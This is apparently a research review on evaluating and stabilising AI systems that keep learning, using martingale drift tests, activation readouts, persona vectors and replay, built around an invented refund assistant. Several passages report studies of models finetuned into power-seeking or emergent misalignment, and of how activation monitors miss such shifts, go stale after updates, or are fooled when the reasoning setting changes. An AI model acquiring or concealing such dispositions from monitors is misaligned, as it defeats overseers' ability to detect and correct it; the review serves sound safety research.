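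Reason and colleagues let an approximate model choose 100 data points, one at a time, to add to an initial 25. With the first calculation, the model chose worse data than random selection did. With the second, it nearly matched a model that chose using exact Bayesian predictions. But when the researchers made the data much less noisy, the second calculation did no better than random selection, because the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were badly wrong.

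They also compared the two calculations in eight kinds of approximate model on 1,000 artificial problems. Depending on the model, the calculations led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. Models with a higher Ψ tended to have more distorted estimates of which data would help. But Ψ had almost no correlation (0.01) with the loss from a changed choice, which depended more on the model's accuracy. The first calculation led to the better choice in 37% to 49% of the disagreements. A high Ψ is therefore a good reason to check a system's decisions but poor evidence that they are bad.

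### Earlier tests on learning within a conversation

Researchers have already used the martingale test on language models, but to study learning that doesn't change the models' weights. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models learn from examples in their context window as a Bayesian would. They drew on *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021), a statistics paper that uses the martingale property as a minimum condition for a sequence of predictions to be coherent.

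Falck and colleagues' motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients, only 50 of whom have results so far. The company running the trial has a language model generate the remaining results one at a time, then uses them to decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model's average prediction should be the same for patient 51 and patient 100. If the average changes as generated results are added to its input, the model is in effect treating its own output as new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

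They tested models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, a model saw 50 results from a biased coin and then generated 25 or 100 more. The researchers compared the generated sequences with those of a Bayesian model given the same 50 results. With 25 further results, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian model, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, many more moved outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, even on the shorter sequences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed in an experiment that described patients' symptoms and diseases in words.

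Falck and colleagues expected models to be more likely to go off course in longer sequences. If the chance is 1% at each step, a model has a 22% chance of going off course at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The experiments used artificial data and models that are now old, but one result still matters for products. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse in the coin experiments than the larger version of GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI had trained the newer models to follow instructions.

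Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, object to treating such failures as all-or-nothing refutations. A model whose predictions change with the order of its examples is less accurate than a Bayesian one, but the loss can be measured and may be small. This is a fair reply to the claim that in-context learning isn't Bayesian at all. It is less useful for the drug trial, where the company needs the invented patients to leave the average unchanged.

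*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes filtering out generated data that would break the property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to the series of answers that a model gives to one question, where it guarantees that the model's beliefs eventually settle.

*Martingale Score* (2025) records a model's belief in each of many claims before and after reasoning, then regresses the change on the first belief. If claims that start at 0.8 rise by 0.06 on average and claims that start at 0.2 fall by 0.06, the slope is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, which means that the model tends to become more confident in whatever it already believed. This test takes much less compute than updating many copies. However, an update that raised every probability by ten points would have a slope of zero, so the evaluator should also report the average change.

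### Running the test on a model that changes its weights

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published this test on a language model that learns by changing its weights. The closest examples come from Reason and colleagues, who took two kinds of small neural network, with roughly 1,250 weights each, and updated them by training them further on old and new data together. The method should in principle carry over to language models, and the refund assistant shows what that would involve.

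The target question should ask for a prediction that staff could check, such as whether an inspection will find a fault in the next late return. The evaluator has to ask every copy in the same way and average repeated answers, so that random variation is not mistaken for a real change. How often the assistant grants refunds would be a poor target, because granting a refund is an action, and the shop may have good reasons to change it that are unrelated to evidence about products.

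Next, the evaluator needs simulated feedback. A frozen copy of the assistant writes the customer messages it expects, answers them, and predicts the ratings. Each batch should be as large as a real one. Simulating feedback may be the hardest part, since a model trained to answer customers may be bad at imitating them. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) reports a similar obstacle. The study could not test the property directly on its decision-making model, because the test requires a model's own distribution over future data.

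The evaluator could use a second model to simulate the customers. But a gap might then arise only because the two models make different predictions about the customers, so it would be safer to report the result as the drift expected under that simulation.

The evaluator then updates a clone on each batch using the developer's full procedure, including any data filtering and any test that a new version must pass before release. If a clone fails the release test, the old version would stay in service, so the evaluator should record the old version's prediction for that round. Updating twice on each batch with different random seeds would show how much of the movement is noise. Repeating the assistant's most recent update on the old data with new seeds also helps, as with BART.

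The number of clones needed depends on the smallest gap that matters. If the clones' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 25 clones has a standard error of 0.03, which is small enough to reveal a ten-point gap. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap would require about 1,800 clones. Extra target questions require no extra updates, because every clone can answer all of them, but they slow the betting test if only one question has a gap. With 100 questions, the bets on that question may have to reach £2,000 instead of £20, and the ten-point example would need about 230 clones instead of 90.

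Judging one update with 100 batches and two seeds would therefore take 200 updates. For a loop like Cursor's, which uses billions of tokens in each cycle, the evaluator would also have to generate hundreds of billions of tokens of imaginary sessions, which is unrealistic for a routine check. A developer could feasibly run the test on a small model that learns from a few hundred conversations. It would take even less compute for a system that learns only through stored memory, where making a clone means copying some text. I would start with memory, because it is also the form of learning that most users already have.

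### Reading the ratio

Ψ can rank systems only if they are tested on the same problem. One of the simpler methods that Reason and colleagues tested had a Ψ of 0.008 on house prices and 0.119 on yacht performance. Ψ also depends on the batch size. For the model that chose its own data, it was 0.046 for an update on a single point and about 0.001 for an update on the whole pool of 1,000 points. If a vendor reports a Ψ of 0.02, the figure means little without the target questions, the batch size and other systems' results on the same test.

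Noisy updates lower Ψ without making the system more coherent. Suppose the assistant's update procedure also adds or subtracts 0.15 at random. The variance doubles to 0.045 and Ψ falls from 0.44 to 0.22, but the average is still 0.40 and the bettor can still take 9.1% of the assistant's wealth. The evaluator can use the second update on each batch to remove this noise from the variance and recover the original Ψ. The results should report the gap itself alongside Ψ.

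A Ψ of zero is not evidence that a system is accurate. An assistant that ignores all feedback has a Ψ of zero, and so does one that conditions perfectly on a false assumption, such as that every late customer is lying. Passing the betting test shows even less, because a system can pass with a Ψ above zero. On the three datasets with numerical outcomes, the estimate of Ψ for the sparse Gaussian process was clearly above zero in all 30 trials, but the test detected the incoherence within 500 rounds in only four of them.

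A system can have the martingale property even as its outputs shrink to almost a single value. *Context Collapse* (2026) analyses a bell-curve model that is repeatedly refitted to samples of its own output, and proves that its mean and variance are both martingales. This means that at every round, the expected value of each after the next round equals its present value. The average variance over all possible histories therefore never changes, but a few histories with very large variance account for most of that average. In one dimension, with ten samples in each round, the variance typically falls to about 1% of its original value after 40 rounds, and the model then generates almost the same number every time.

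## Looking for incoherence inside the system

An evaluator can find scatter, contradiction and drift by asking the system questions and counting its answers. Looking inside the system requires access to its weights or activations, which most outsiders can't get, but it might give earlier warning of a change or reveal conflicts that the test items miss.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the clearest case of a missed conflict. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested how often each copy declined resources or access beyond what its task needed. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers declined them 1.2 percentage points less often than the copy trained only on correct answers,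 a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same copy declined them 30.4 points less often.

The copy's activations had also moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, 71% as far as those of a copy trained entirely on harmful advice. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would have passed the model despite this change, and measuring its activations would have given them a reason to look again. But Kaplan found the same shift by asking ordinary questions with reasoning turned off.

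The evidence for early warning is weaker. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored the activations of four models during training. Training led to broad misalignment in 24 runs. The activation-based alarm went off before the behaviour crossed the researchers' threshold in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in 4. The alarm therefore rarely gives advance notice, but once calibrated it takes little compute to run, so it can help decide when to do a full behavioural test.

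### Distances between versions

The distance between two versions' weights is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If it is zero, the weights have not changed. A larger distance is little evidence of incoherence by itself. In the invented two-weight assistant, the update that made refunds depend on tone moved the weights by 2.12, while the one that treated everyone alike moved them by 3. In a large network, swapping two units along with all their connections changes many weights without changing any answers.

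Kullback–Leibler divergence instead compares the probabilities that two versions give to each possible output y:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new(y) ln( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

If the chance of granting a request rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the divergence is about 0.116. In the drift tests, the bet on that shift has the same average growth per reply, so divergence measures how quickly evidence of a change builds up. An evaluator who has the model's exact probabilities can detect shifts too small to show up in a few sampled replies.

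However, divergence counts every change in wording. A version that starts its refusals with "Unfortunately" instead of "Sorry" can have a high divergence from the old one while making the same decisions. Developers often limit divergence during training, but the average can stay low even when a version reverses its decisions on some requests. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 5% on one request in a hundred and nothing else changes, the average divergence is under 0.03.

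Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two versions represent the same inputs. The evaluator runs a set of test items through both versions, records the activations at one layer and subtracts each version's average activation. For each version, the evaluator then makes a table of the overlaps between every pair of items. CKA measures how similar the two tables are:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

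K and L are the tables, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) explains that it stays near 1 if the activations only rotate, even when each one looks very different from before.

A made-up example shows what CKA can miss. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 10 for a late request and −10 otherwise. The second is 1 if the customer has a receipt and −1 if not. The test items are the four possible combinations, and a readout uses the second number to detect a receipt.

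| What the update does to the layer | CKA | Old readout | Refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two numbers | 1 | Right half the time | Always right |
| Sets the second number to 0 | 0.99995 | Right half the time | Right half the time |
| Shrinks the first number to ±1 and enlarges the second to ±10 | 0.02 | Always right | Always right |

The only update that leaves the old readout working has the lowest score. The second update erases all information about receipts but hardly changes the score, because that information made up a small part of the layer's activity. A CKA score also covers only the inputs in the sample, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. CKA is useful for finding where a network has changed. For example, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest changes in the later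 layers of every model it tested.

### Readouts and directions for traits

To build a readout, the evaluator collects labelled inputs, records the activations x, and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w · x + b is high when the property is present. A common measure of success is AUC, the probability that a random input with the property scores higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

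A readout may succeed just by picking up on particular words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) checks this by training readouts for harmful requests on XSTest, a set that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe questions. For example, one question asks about killing a computer process and another about killing a person. The readouts scored 0.15 to 0.20 AUC higher than a classifier given only the text. On a second test set, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the readouts flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

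In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and used the difference in activations as the trait's direction. These directions predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. Adding activation along a direction could cause misalignment, and subtracting it could suppress the misalignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) later found that training data that moved activations further along an "evil" direction also led to stronger expression of that trait.

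Nghiem and colleagues compared a persona vector with other measurement methods. Before training each model, they computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and acceptance of correction. For each trait, they asked the model 30 questions under five instructions that expressed the trait and five that opposed it, and took the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions as the direction. During fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts moved along each direction. They then used a predictor fitted on four training sets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these movements.

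The table gives results for 468 checkpoints from three other training sets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned.

| What the predictor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
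| Distance moved by the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector ("evil") | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The good results did not carry over to every setting. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the same type of predictor to a larger Qwen model without refitting it, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting cut the miss rate to 16.4%. A predictor calibrated on well-behaved models also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. This is a serious limit for a system that keeps learning, because each update starts from the model the previous update produced.

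Harmless training also shifts the readings. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model's behaviour less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content. On some traits, two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. An evaluator therefore needs a copy trained on the same amount of similar but harmless data, and preferably several seeds, to attribute a shift to harmful content.

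### Why internal change is not incoherence

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift as change in how a network represents a task while its performance stays the same. The paper reviews the evidence from brains and artificial networks. Researchers have observed drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. Individual neurons change what they respond to over days or weeks, yet the information in large groups of neurons often stays comparatively stable. Drift is strongest in the hippocampus, which is important for recent memories. It isn't universal, since bats flying fixed routes keep very stable representations.

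Artificial networks can drift in the same way. If a network rehearses old examples while learning new ones, its later layers can adjust to changes in the earlier layers, which can keep its performance steady. Training methods that penalise changes to important weights counteract this drift. A network can therefore be reliable whether or not its representations are stable.

Suppose the refund assistant has a readout for whether a customer is reporting a genuine fault. The readout is right 90% of the time on the reference version but only 60% of the time after a month of updates. When an evaluator refits it to the new version, it is right 89% of the time. The information is still in the activations, but the updates changed where it is encoded, so an evaluator who used only the old readout might wrongly conclude that the assistant can no longer recognise genuine faults.

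A rotation could cause this. Suppose the two kinds of report form equally spread, bell-shaped clouds of activations. Turning the line joining their centers by an angle a then lowers the old readout's accuracy from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 × cos a), where Φ is the conversion used earlier for preferences. A turn of 35° would lower accuracy by about 5 points, and it would take a turn of about 79° to lower it to 60%.

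Alternatively, the direction may still work but the cut-off may be wrong. If all the scores have risen, the readout can still rank genuine faults above excuses while classifying nearly everything as genuine. In one test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), resetting the cut-off on harmless prompts raised average accuracy across the two classes from 60.2% to 71.3%. But in a set of twelve tests on Llama, resetting helped in eight and hurt in four.

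Readouts often go stale after fine-tuning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze readouts for four properties and applied them to updated versions of two models. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in under 4% of cases. Refitting the readout, which Duan did in 42 cases, recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

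Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. The evaluator runs the same prompts through both versions, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old readout to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or got back above 0.70.

Tsatsos found much less staleness. Further training had turned the direction for harmful requests by 17° to 35°, but on XSTest the old readout's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. These results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to, because one of Duan's four readouts also used XSTest and it was the most stable, with large drops in only 7.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the personal information readout. An evaluator who finds that one of a system's readouts still works therefore can't assume that the others do.

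Refitting a readout does not always recover its lost accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model with 7 billion weights through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a readout frozen at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Refitting the readout at each checkpoint recovered only about half the loss, with accuracy still falling to 79.2%. The model may have lost some of the information, or may hold it in a form that a simple readout cannot detect.

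A readout's accuracy also depends on the position its activations come from. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested readouts for who wrote a text. Those that used activations from the text itself worked almost as well on other versions of the model as on the version they were trained on. At the position where the model forms its answer, readouts became less accurate after further training in four of six model families, even when they were trained and tested on the same version.

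After each update to the weights, the evaluator should therefore refit the readout before relying on it, then check whether its results match a difference in behaviour. The evaluator also needs a control property that the update had no reason to affect. For the refund assistant, this could be whether a message mentions a kettle. If the accuracy of the old readouts for faults and kettles falls from 90% to 60%, the whole layer has probably shifted. If only the fault readout gets worse, the change is more specific. Tsatsos compared the direction for harmful requests with 38 unrelated directions and found that training on a stronger model's reasoning had rotated it about as much as the others.

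The refitted readout should also beat a text-only classifier. If a classifier using only word counts can identify 89% of the cases, the same result from the readout is poor evidence that the assistant represents anything beyond the words.

### A stored note that contradicts the weights

True internal mismatch is easiest to show with stored memory, because the evaluator can remove the memory and ask again.

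Suppose the refund assistant's weights favour the 30-day rule and a note gives 45 days. The evaluator sends the request about the 40-day-old kettle 100 times under each of three conditions. The assistant grants 80 refunds with the note, 5 without it, and 6 with an irrelevant note of the same length. The irrelevant note makes little difference, so the content of the 45-day note must conflict with the weights. The 20 refusals with the 45-day note suggest that the assistant still sometimes follows the 30-day rule.

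A conflict doesn't always change the answer. Kaplan preceded each question with 100 exchanges in which the original Qwen model appeared to have given harmful medical advice. None of the model's answers to new medical questions were harmful, and its self-interest score moved by less than a point. But it left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. After correct examples, it answered all 240. An evaluator who discarded unfinished replies would miss this sign of conflict. The exchanges were not stored memories. A retrieved note also reaches the model as text, but few notes are as long as 100 exchanges.

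A readout that detects "45 days" after the assistant has read the note may be detecting only the words in the note. Ravulapalli and Chadha found this problem in a task where a model must track the contents of several boxes. Their readout identified the contents first stated in the text with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the contents after later changes with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29. If the assistant's readout has the same problem, the difference between 80 refunds and 5 is still good evidence of a conflict, but the readout adds no further evidence.

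### An old rule that survives an update

An update can add a new disposition without removing the old one. When Kaplan let the copy trained on 75% harmful advice reason for 256 tokens, the shift in its self-interest answers shrank from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning short. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with a row of dots shrank the shift from 22.9 points to 14.9, though this result is less certain. The same weights supported two dispositions, and the reasoning setting, which operators often change to save money, determined which one users would see.

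One possible explanation is that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning also made every copy more aligned, which leaves less room for differences between them, but Kaplan argues this can't account for a 30-point gap.

Attempts to edit out a disposition can also leave it in place. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that three kinds of edit to a model's weights after training failed to remove its misaligned disposition. In the clearest case, the misalignment came back at the same dose as in an unedited model, and about 97% of the internal signal re-formed in the part of the activations that the edit had cleared. These results come from a single model and concern a trait, which may behave differently from a fact.

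Finding an old fact inside the model is not enough to show a mismatch. Suppose a developer changes the return period in an assistant's instructions from 30 to 45 days, and a readout still detects "30 days" when a customer asks about returns. The assistant may only be remembering that the period used to be 30 days, just as a person can remember a friend's old address after learning the new one. The evaluator should report a mismatch only if the old figure still affects a decision, for instance if the assistant refuses a refund on day 40 when the customer words the request in certain ways.

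Behavioural tests can show whether an old answer still affects a model's decisions. Old answers probably survive in the edited Qwen3 model that often failed on paraphrases of its edited prompts, although some of those failures may have been new mistakes. There is no evidence of a conflict if the old figure affects no decision and the readout reflects only the rule's history or the topic of returns.

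### A readout that disagrees with the stated answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list that paired names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for the task of one name. When a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights answered wrongly, a readout of its activations still identified the right task 95% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice among the six tasks on the list. The model may have had the answer but failed to give it, though this result alone doesn't prove that.

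Their counterexample, adapted here to the refund assistant, shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the assistant's score for granting a claim is always 0, while its score for refusing is −1 if the claim is fraudulent and −2 if it is valid. The assistant chooses the action with the higher score, so it grants every claim. A readout of the internal state could be right about every claim that the assistant gets wrong. But the refusal score contains the same information, so none is lost on the way to the output. Adding 1.5 to the refusal score would correct every decision.

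A better test compares a classifier that uses the internal state with one that uses the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test with new wordings. On 193 errors late in training, the classifier using the final internal state was right 14.0% of the time, and the one using output scores was right 18.1% of the time. A more sensitive comparison of their probabilities found no clear difference. The test had only 20 training examples for each possible answer, so it can't rule out that the internal state holds information that never reaches the scores, but it does show that the 95% figure is not enough to establish such a loss.

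Changing the activations provides more direct evidence. Pushing them toward the task the readout had identified corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The readout had therefore found a direction that could change the answer, although the model may not normally use it.

If a readout fails these checks, the evaluator can still report that the readout disagrees with the system's answers. Claiming that the system believes one thing and says another would require better evidence and would assume that the system has a single set of beliefs. The evaluator can still test whether the disagreement matters to customers. If rewording changes the refund assistant's decisions more often on claims where the readout and the reply disagree, the readout can help find contradictions that the existing test items miss.

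## Keeping a learning system coherent, and what it costs

Most methods for keeping a learning system stable come from research on forgetting, so they protect old answers. If those answers contradict one another, protecting all of them preserves the contradiction.

The invented two-weight refund assistant shows how this happens. Conflicting feedback from staff and customers left it with weights of (0.5, 1.5). A late formal request scores 2 and is refused, while a late casual request scores −1 and gets a refund. Suppose the shop now trains the assistant to score the casual request 2 as well. The two requests have no overlap, so an ordinary update moves the weights to (2, 0) and removes the contradiction. But if the developer also retrains on stored conversations to prevent forgetting, and those conversations include three old casual refunds for every correction, the casual score settles at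 the average of the four targets, (2 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25. Customers who write casually then still get refunds that customers who write formally don't.

### Replaying old data

Replay mixes stored examples from earlier learning into each new update, and works well against forgetting if those examples are good. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights to turn operators' plain-language requests into settings for a computing platform. When the model learned one family of requests after another, it began to leave out standard clauses from the earlier families and to output settings that did not exist. Replay kept its forgetting score at or below 0.07 and its overall score within 0.05 of that of a model trained on all the families together. The experiments covered one model and two training orders.

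Even a few old examples help. The method in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) used four or eight of them and recovered 46.6% of what a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights forgot under ordinary fine-tuning, and 69.4% for a model with 4 billion weights. Every method in the comparison learned the new examples perfectly, so testing only on those would have shown no difference between the methods.

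Replay also repeats mistakes. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested a situation much like the refund assistant's. Two small Qwen3 models worked through 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop or customer service desk. Each night, training changed a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model, using the attempts a "judge" had accepted and the 150 most recent training examples from earlier nights. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, some a year long, with different judges.

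Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp also tried using a separate frozen model to read the customer's reaction. An early version of this reader counted polite thanks as approval even when the attempt had failed, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those trained on true outcomes. By day 60, they had declined to the level of the self-judging models because strict screening had left too few lessons, though the lessons were still clean.

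Screening customers' reactions can't supply information the customers never had. At the simulated service desk, customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request, and 80% of the lessons the agent learned were failures they had thanked it for. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a larger share of failures among the lessons tended to have worse final performance (correlation −0.81). These results come from simulated customers and very small models, but real customers can also be polite about failures.

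Screening the store also lets a developer use replay to remove a contradiction, by taking out the old casual refunds before retraining. *CARE* (2026) describes such screening for customer service agents in production. It judges whole conversations, because a reply that is right in one business situation may be wrong in another. It first rejects conversations with language faults or invalid sequences of actions, then uses a model to look for errors that evidence from the business records can support. That could catch a refund outside the policy even when the customer gave a high rating.

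The main price of replay is keeping the data, and a company may lack the space or the right to keep it. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tried a way around this at the engineering company Bosch. Under certain conditions, a trained network's weights are close to a weighted sum of the gradients from its training examples:

θ ≈ Σ λ_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i)

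Here Φ is the network's output, x_i is an example and λ_i is its share of the sum. The method starts with random examples and adjusts them until the sum matches the weights, then mixes these reconstructed examples with the new data. The researchers report large gains on public image and industrial datasets, on predictive maintenance data from a high-volume machining process, and on streaming machine data.

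This is a useful success on a narrow problem. The aim was to slow forgetting, and none of the data was language. The earlier version of the paper, by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), restricts the theory to networks without certain common components. It also measures accuracy on old tasks, not whether the answers agree. The technique comes from research on recovering private training data, so a company that deletes its records may still hold some of them in its model's weights.

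### Limiting changes to weights or outputs

Elastic weight consolidation, published by James Kirkpatrick and others in 2017, avoids storing old data by penalising changes to the weights that mattered for old tasks. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θ_i* is a weight's old value, F_i estimates its importance to the old tasks and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

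The method works on the two lessons from the earlier example, which were to refuse (1, 0) with a score of 1 and to grant (0.6, 0.8) with a score of −1. Only the first weight matters for the first lesson, so a strong penalty holds that weight at 1. The second lesson can then change only the second weight, and training arrives at weights of (1, −2), which satisfy both lessons exactly. But both weights matter for the assistant that treats casual and formal customers differently. If each has an importance of 1 and λ is 12, training on the squared error leaves the corrected casual score at −0.25, the same score as with replay.

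Elastic weight consolidation has had disappointing results in larger networks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a test on robot tasks in which the method was worse than ordinary fine-tuning at both keeping old skills and learning new ones. It is now mainly of historical interest, although the idea of limiting change is still used in a better form.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that changes in a model's outputs predict forgetting much better than changes in its weights. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers from elsewhere, with on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains it on answers it has just produced. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights learned mathematics, chemistry or how to use software tools, and a larger robot model learned to pick up a can. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and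 tested them on unrelated abilities. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning substantially damaged them.

The difference came from how far each method moved the model's output probabilities on the new task. Suppose the refund assistant answers a late request by granting it 50% of the time, citing the policy 40% of the time and offering a repair 10% of the time. Only the last two replies are acceptable. Reinforcement learning that rewards them equally can remove the refunds and keep the 4-to-1 ratio between the other replies, giving 80% and 20%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old version is then ln 2, or 0.69. Supervised training on examples that all offer a repair would give a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30, for the same success rate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping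 the old proportions among acceptable answers gives the smallest divergence of any distribution that produces only acceptable answers.

In a small image network, a quadratic function of divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The best predictor was the divergence from the old version to the new one, D(old ‖ new), though the reverse direction predicted forgetting almost as well. Weight changes scaled by importance, which elastic weight consolidation penalises, explained 58%. For the language models, divergence explained 71%.

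Other training methods can limit forgetting too. In the small network, supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a chemistry test, training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising the wrong ones, gave much the same benefit. These results give developers another reason to keep a loop like Cursor's on-policy, although Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier models and don't know why larger divergence causes more forgetting.

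A system can stay close to its old outputs and still be inconsistent. The smallest update that satisfies a casual customer's complaint changes the answer to that customer but not the formal answer. If each update stays close only to the previous version, small changes can accumulate without limit. Tying every update to the reference version prevents this, but also hinders changes the shop wants, such as a new return period.

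### Separate modules for users or tasks

A developer can also keep lessons separate, usually by using adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Transformer reports that one adapter needs only about as much memory as a short phone video. Adapters suit small adjustments but can't handle large changes in skill.

Freezing old modules can prevent forgetting entirely, but according to Janetzky and colleagues, the network then keeps growing and usually needs the current task to be identified. *Physical AI* also lists the work of retrieving modules, routing requests to them and maintaining them. Adapters don't protect what they learned earlier, either. Kongsilp's self-judging models got worse regardless of the adapter's design.

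Separate modules suit personal preferences, because users who want different things no longer train the same weights. They are riskier for shared rules. Suppose the shop has a returns module that grants 5% of late requests and a complaints module that grants 90%. If the system sends 90% of late requests for "a refund" to the returns module but only 30% of those for "my money back", and the rest to the complaints module, customers succeed 13.5% of the time with the first wording and 64.5% with the second. The assistant can therefore be inconsistent even if each module is consistent, so an evaluator has to test the complete system, and the shop needs to keep its refund rule in a place that every module uses.

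### Checking a readable memory

Text memories let staff read, correct and delete what a system has learned. A developer can also check each memory before saving it. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares every new item with the most similar stored ones and uses a language model to judge whether they conflict. If they do, the system updates the old item, rejects the new one or flags both for a person to review.

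The right response to a conflict depends on its type. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a new fact that replaces an old one, a correction of something that was always wrong, and two facts that hold in different contexts. If the shop offers 45 days to loyalty members and 30 to everyone else, a system that always keeps the newest memory will give one group the wrong period.

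Comparing only similar items reduces computation but misses some conflicts. A store of 1,000 memories contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and three memories can conflict even when every pair is compatible. The model doing the checking may also fail. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models trained to follow instructions failed consistently to recognise contradictions, including models with 24 to 27 billion weights. Most models got only 20 trials, but the failures were much too regular to be due to chance. Training seemed to matter more than size, so a developer should test the checker on planted contradictions.

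More checking can make a model reject valid memories. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) asked models to verify valid memories, then added four conditions that were independently known to be true. The share of valid memories accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for a Gemma model and from 97.4% to 35.5% for a Llama model, but hardly changed for a Qwen model. A strict checker could therefore keep a memory free of contradictions by rejecting almost everything, including valid memories.

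A system can save the right note and still not use it. *Use and Disuse* (2026) found cases in which a memory system lost an update while condensing its notes, and others in which it kept the evidence but still chose the outdated value. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) proposes diagnostic tests that measure separately whether a system adopts an update and whether it preserves the history. The refund assistant, for example, should apply the new return period to new purchases and still be able to retrieve the old one when a customer asks about a purchase from last month. Checking only the notes won't reveal a conflict between a note and a rule in the model's weights.

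### Corrections between updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could give a model a little character training each day before redeploying it. Character training teaches a model the personality and values its developer wants. It pulls the model towards a fixed standard, whereas replay pulls it towards whatever it did before, so character training can remove contradictions that the standard covers. The paper is cautiously optimistic about the idea but reports no test of it.

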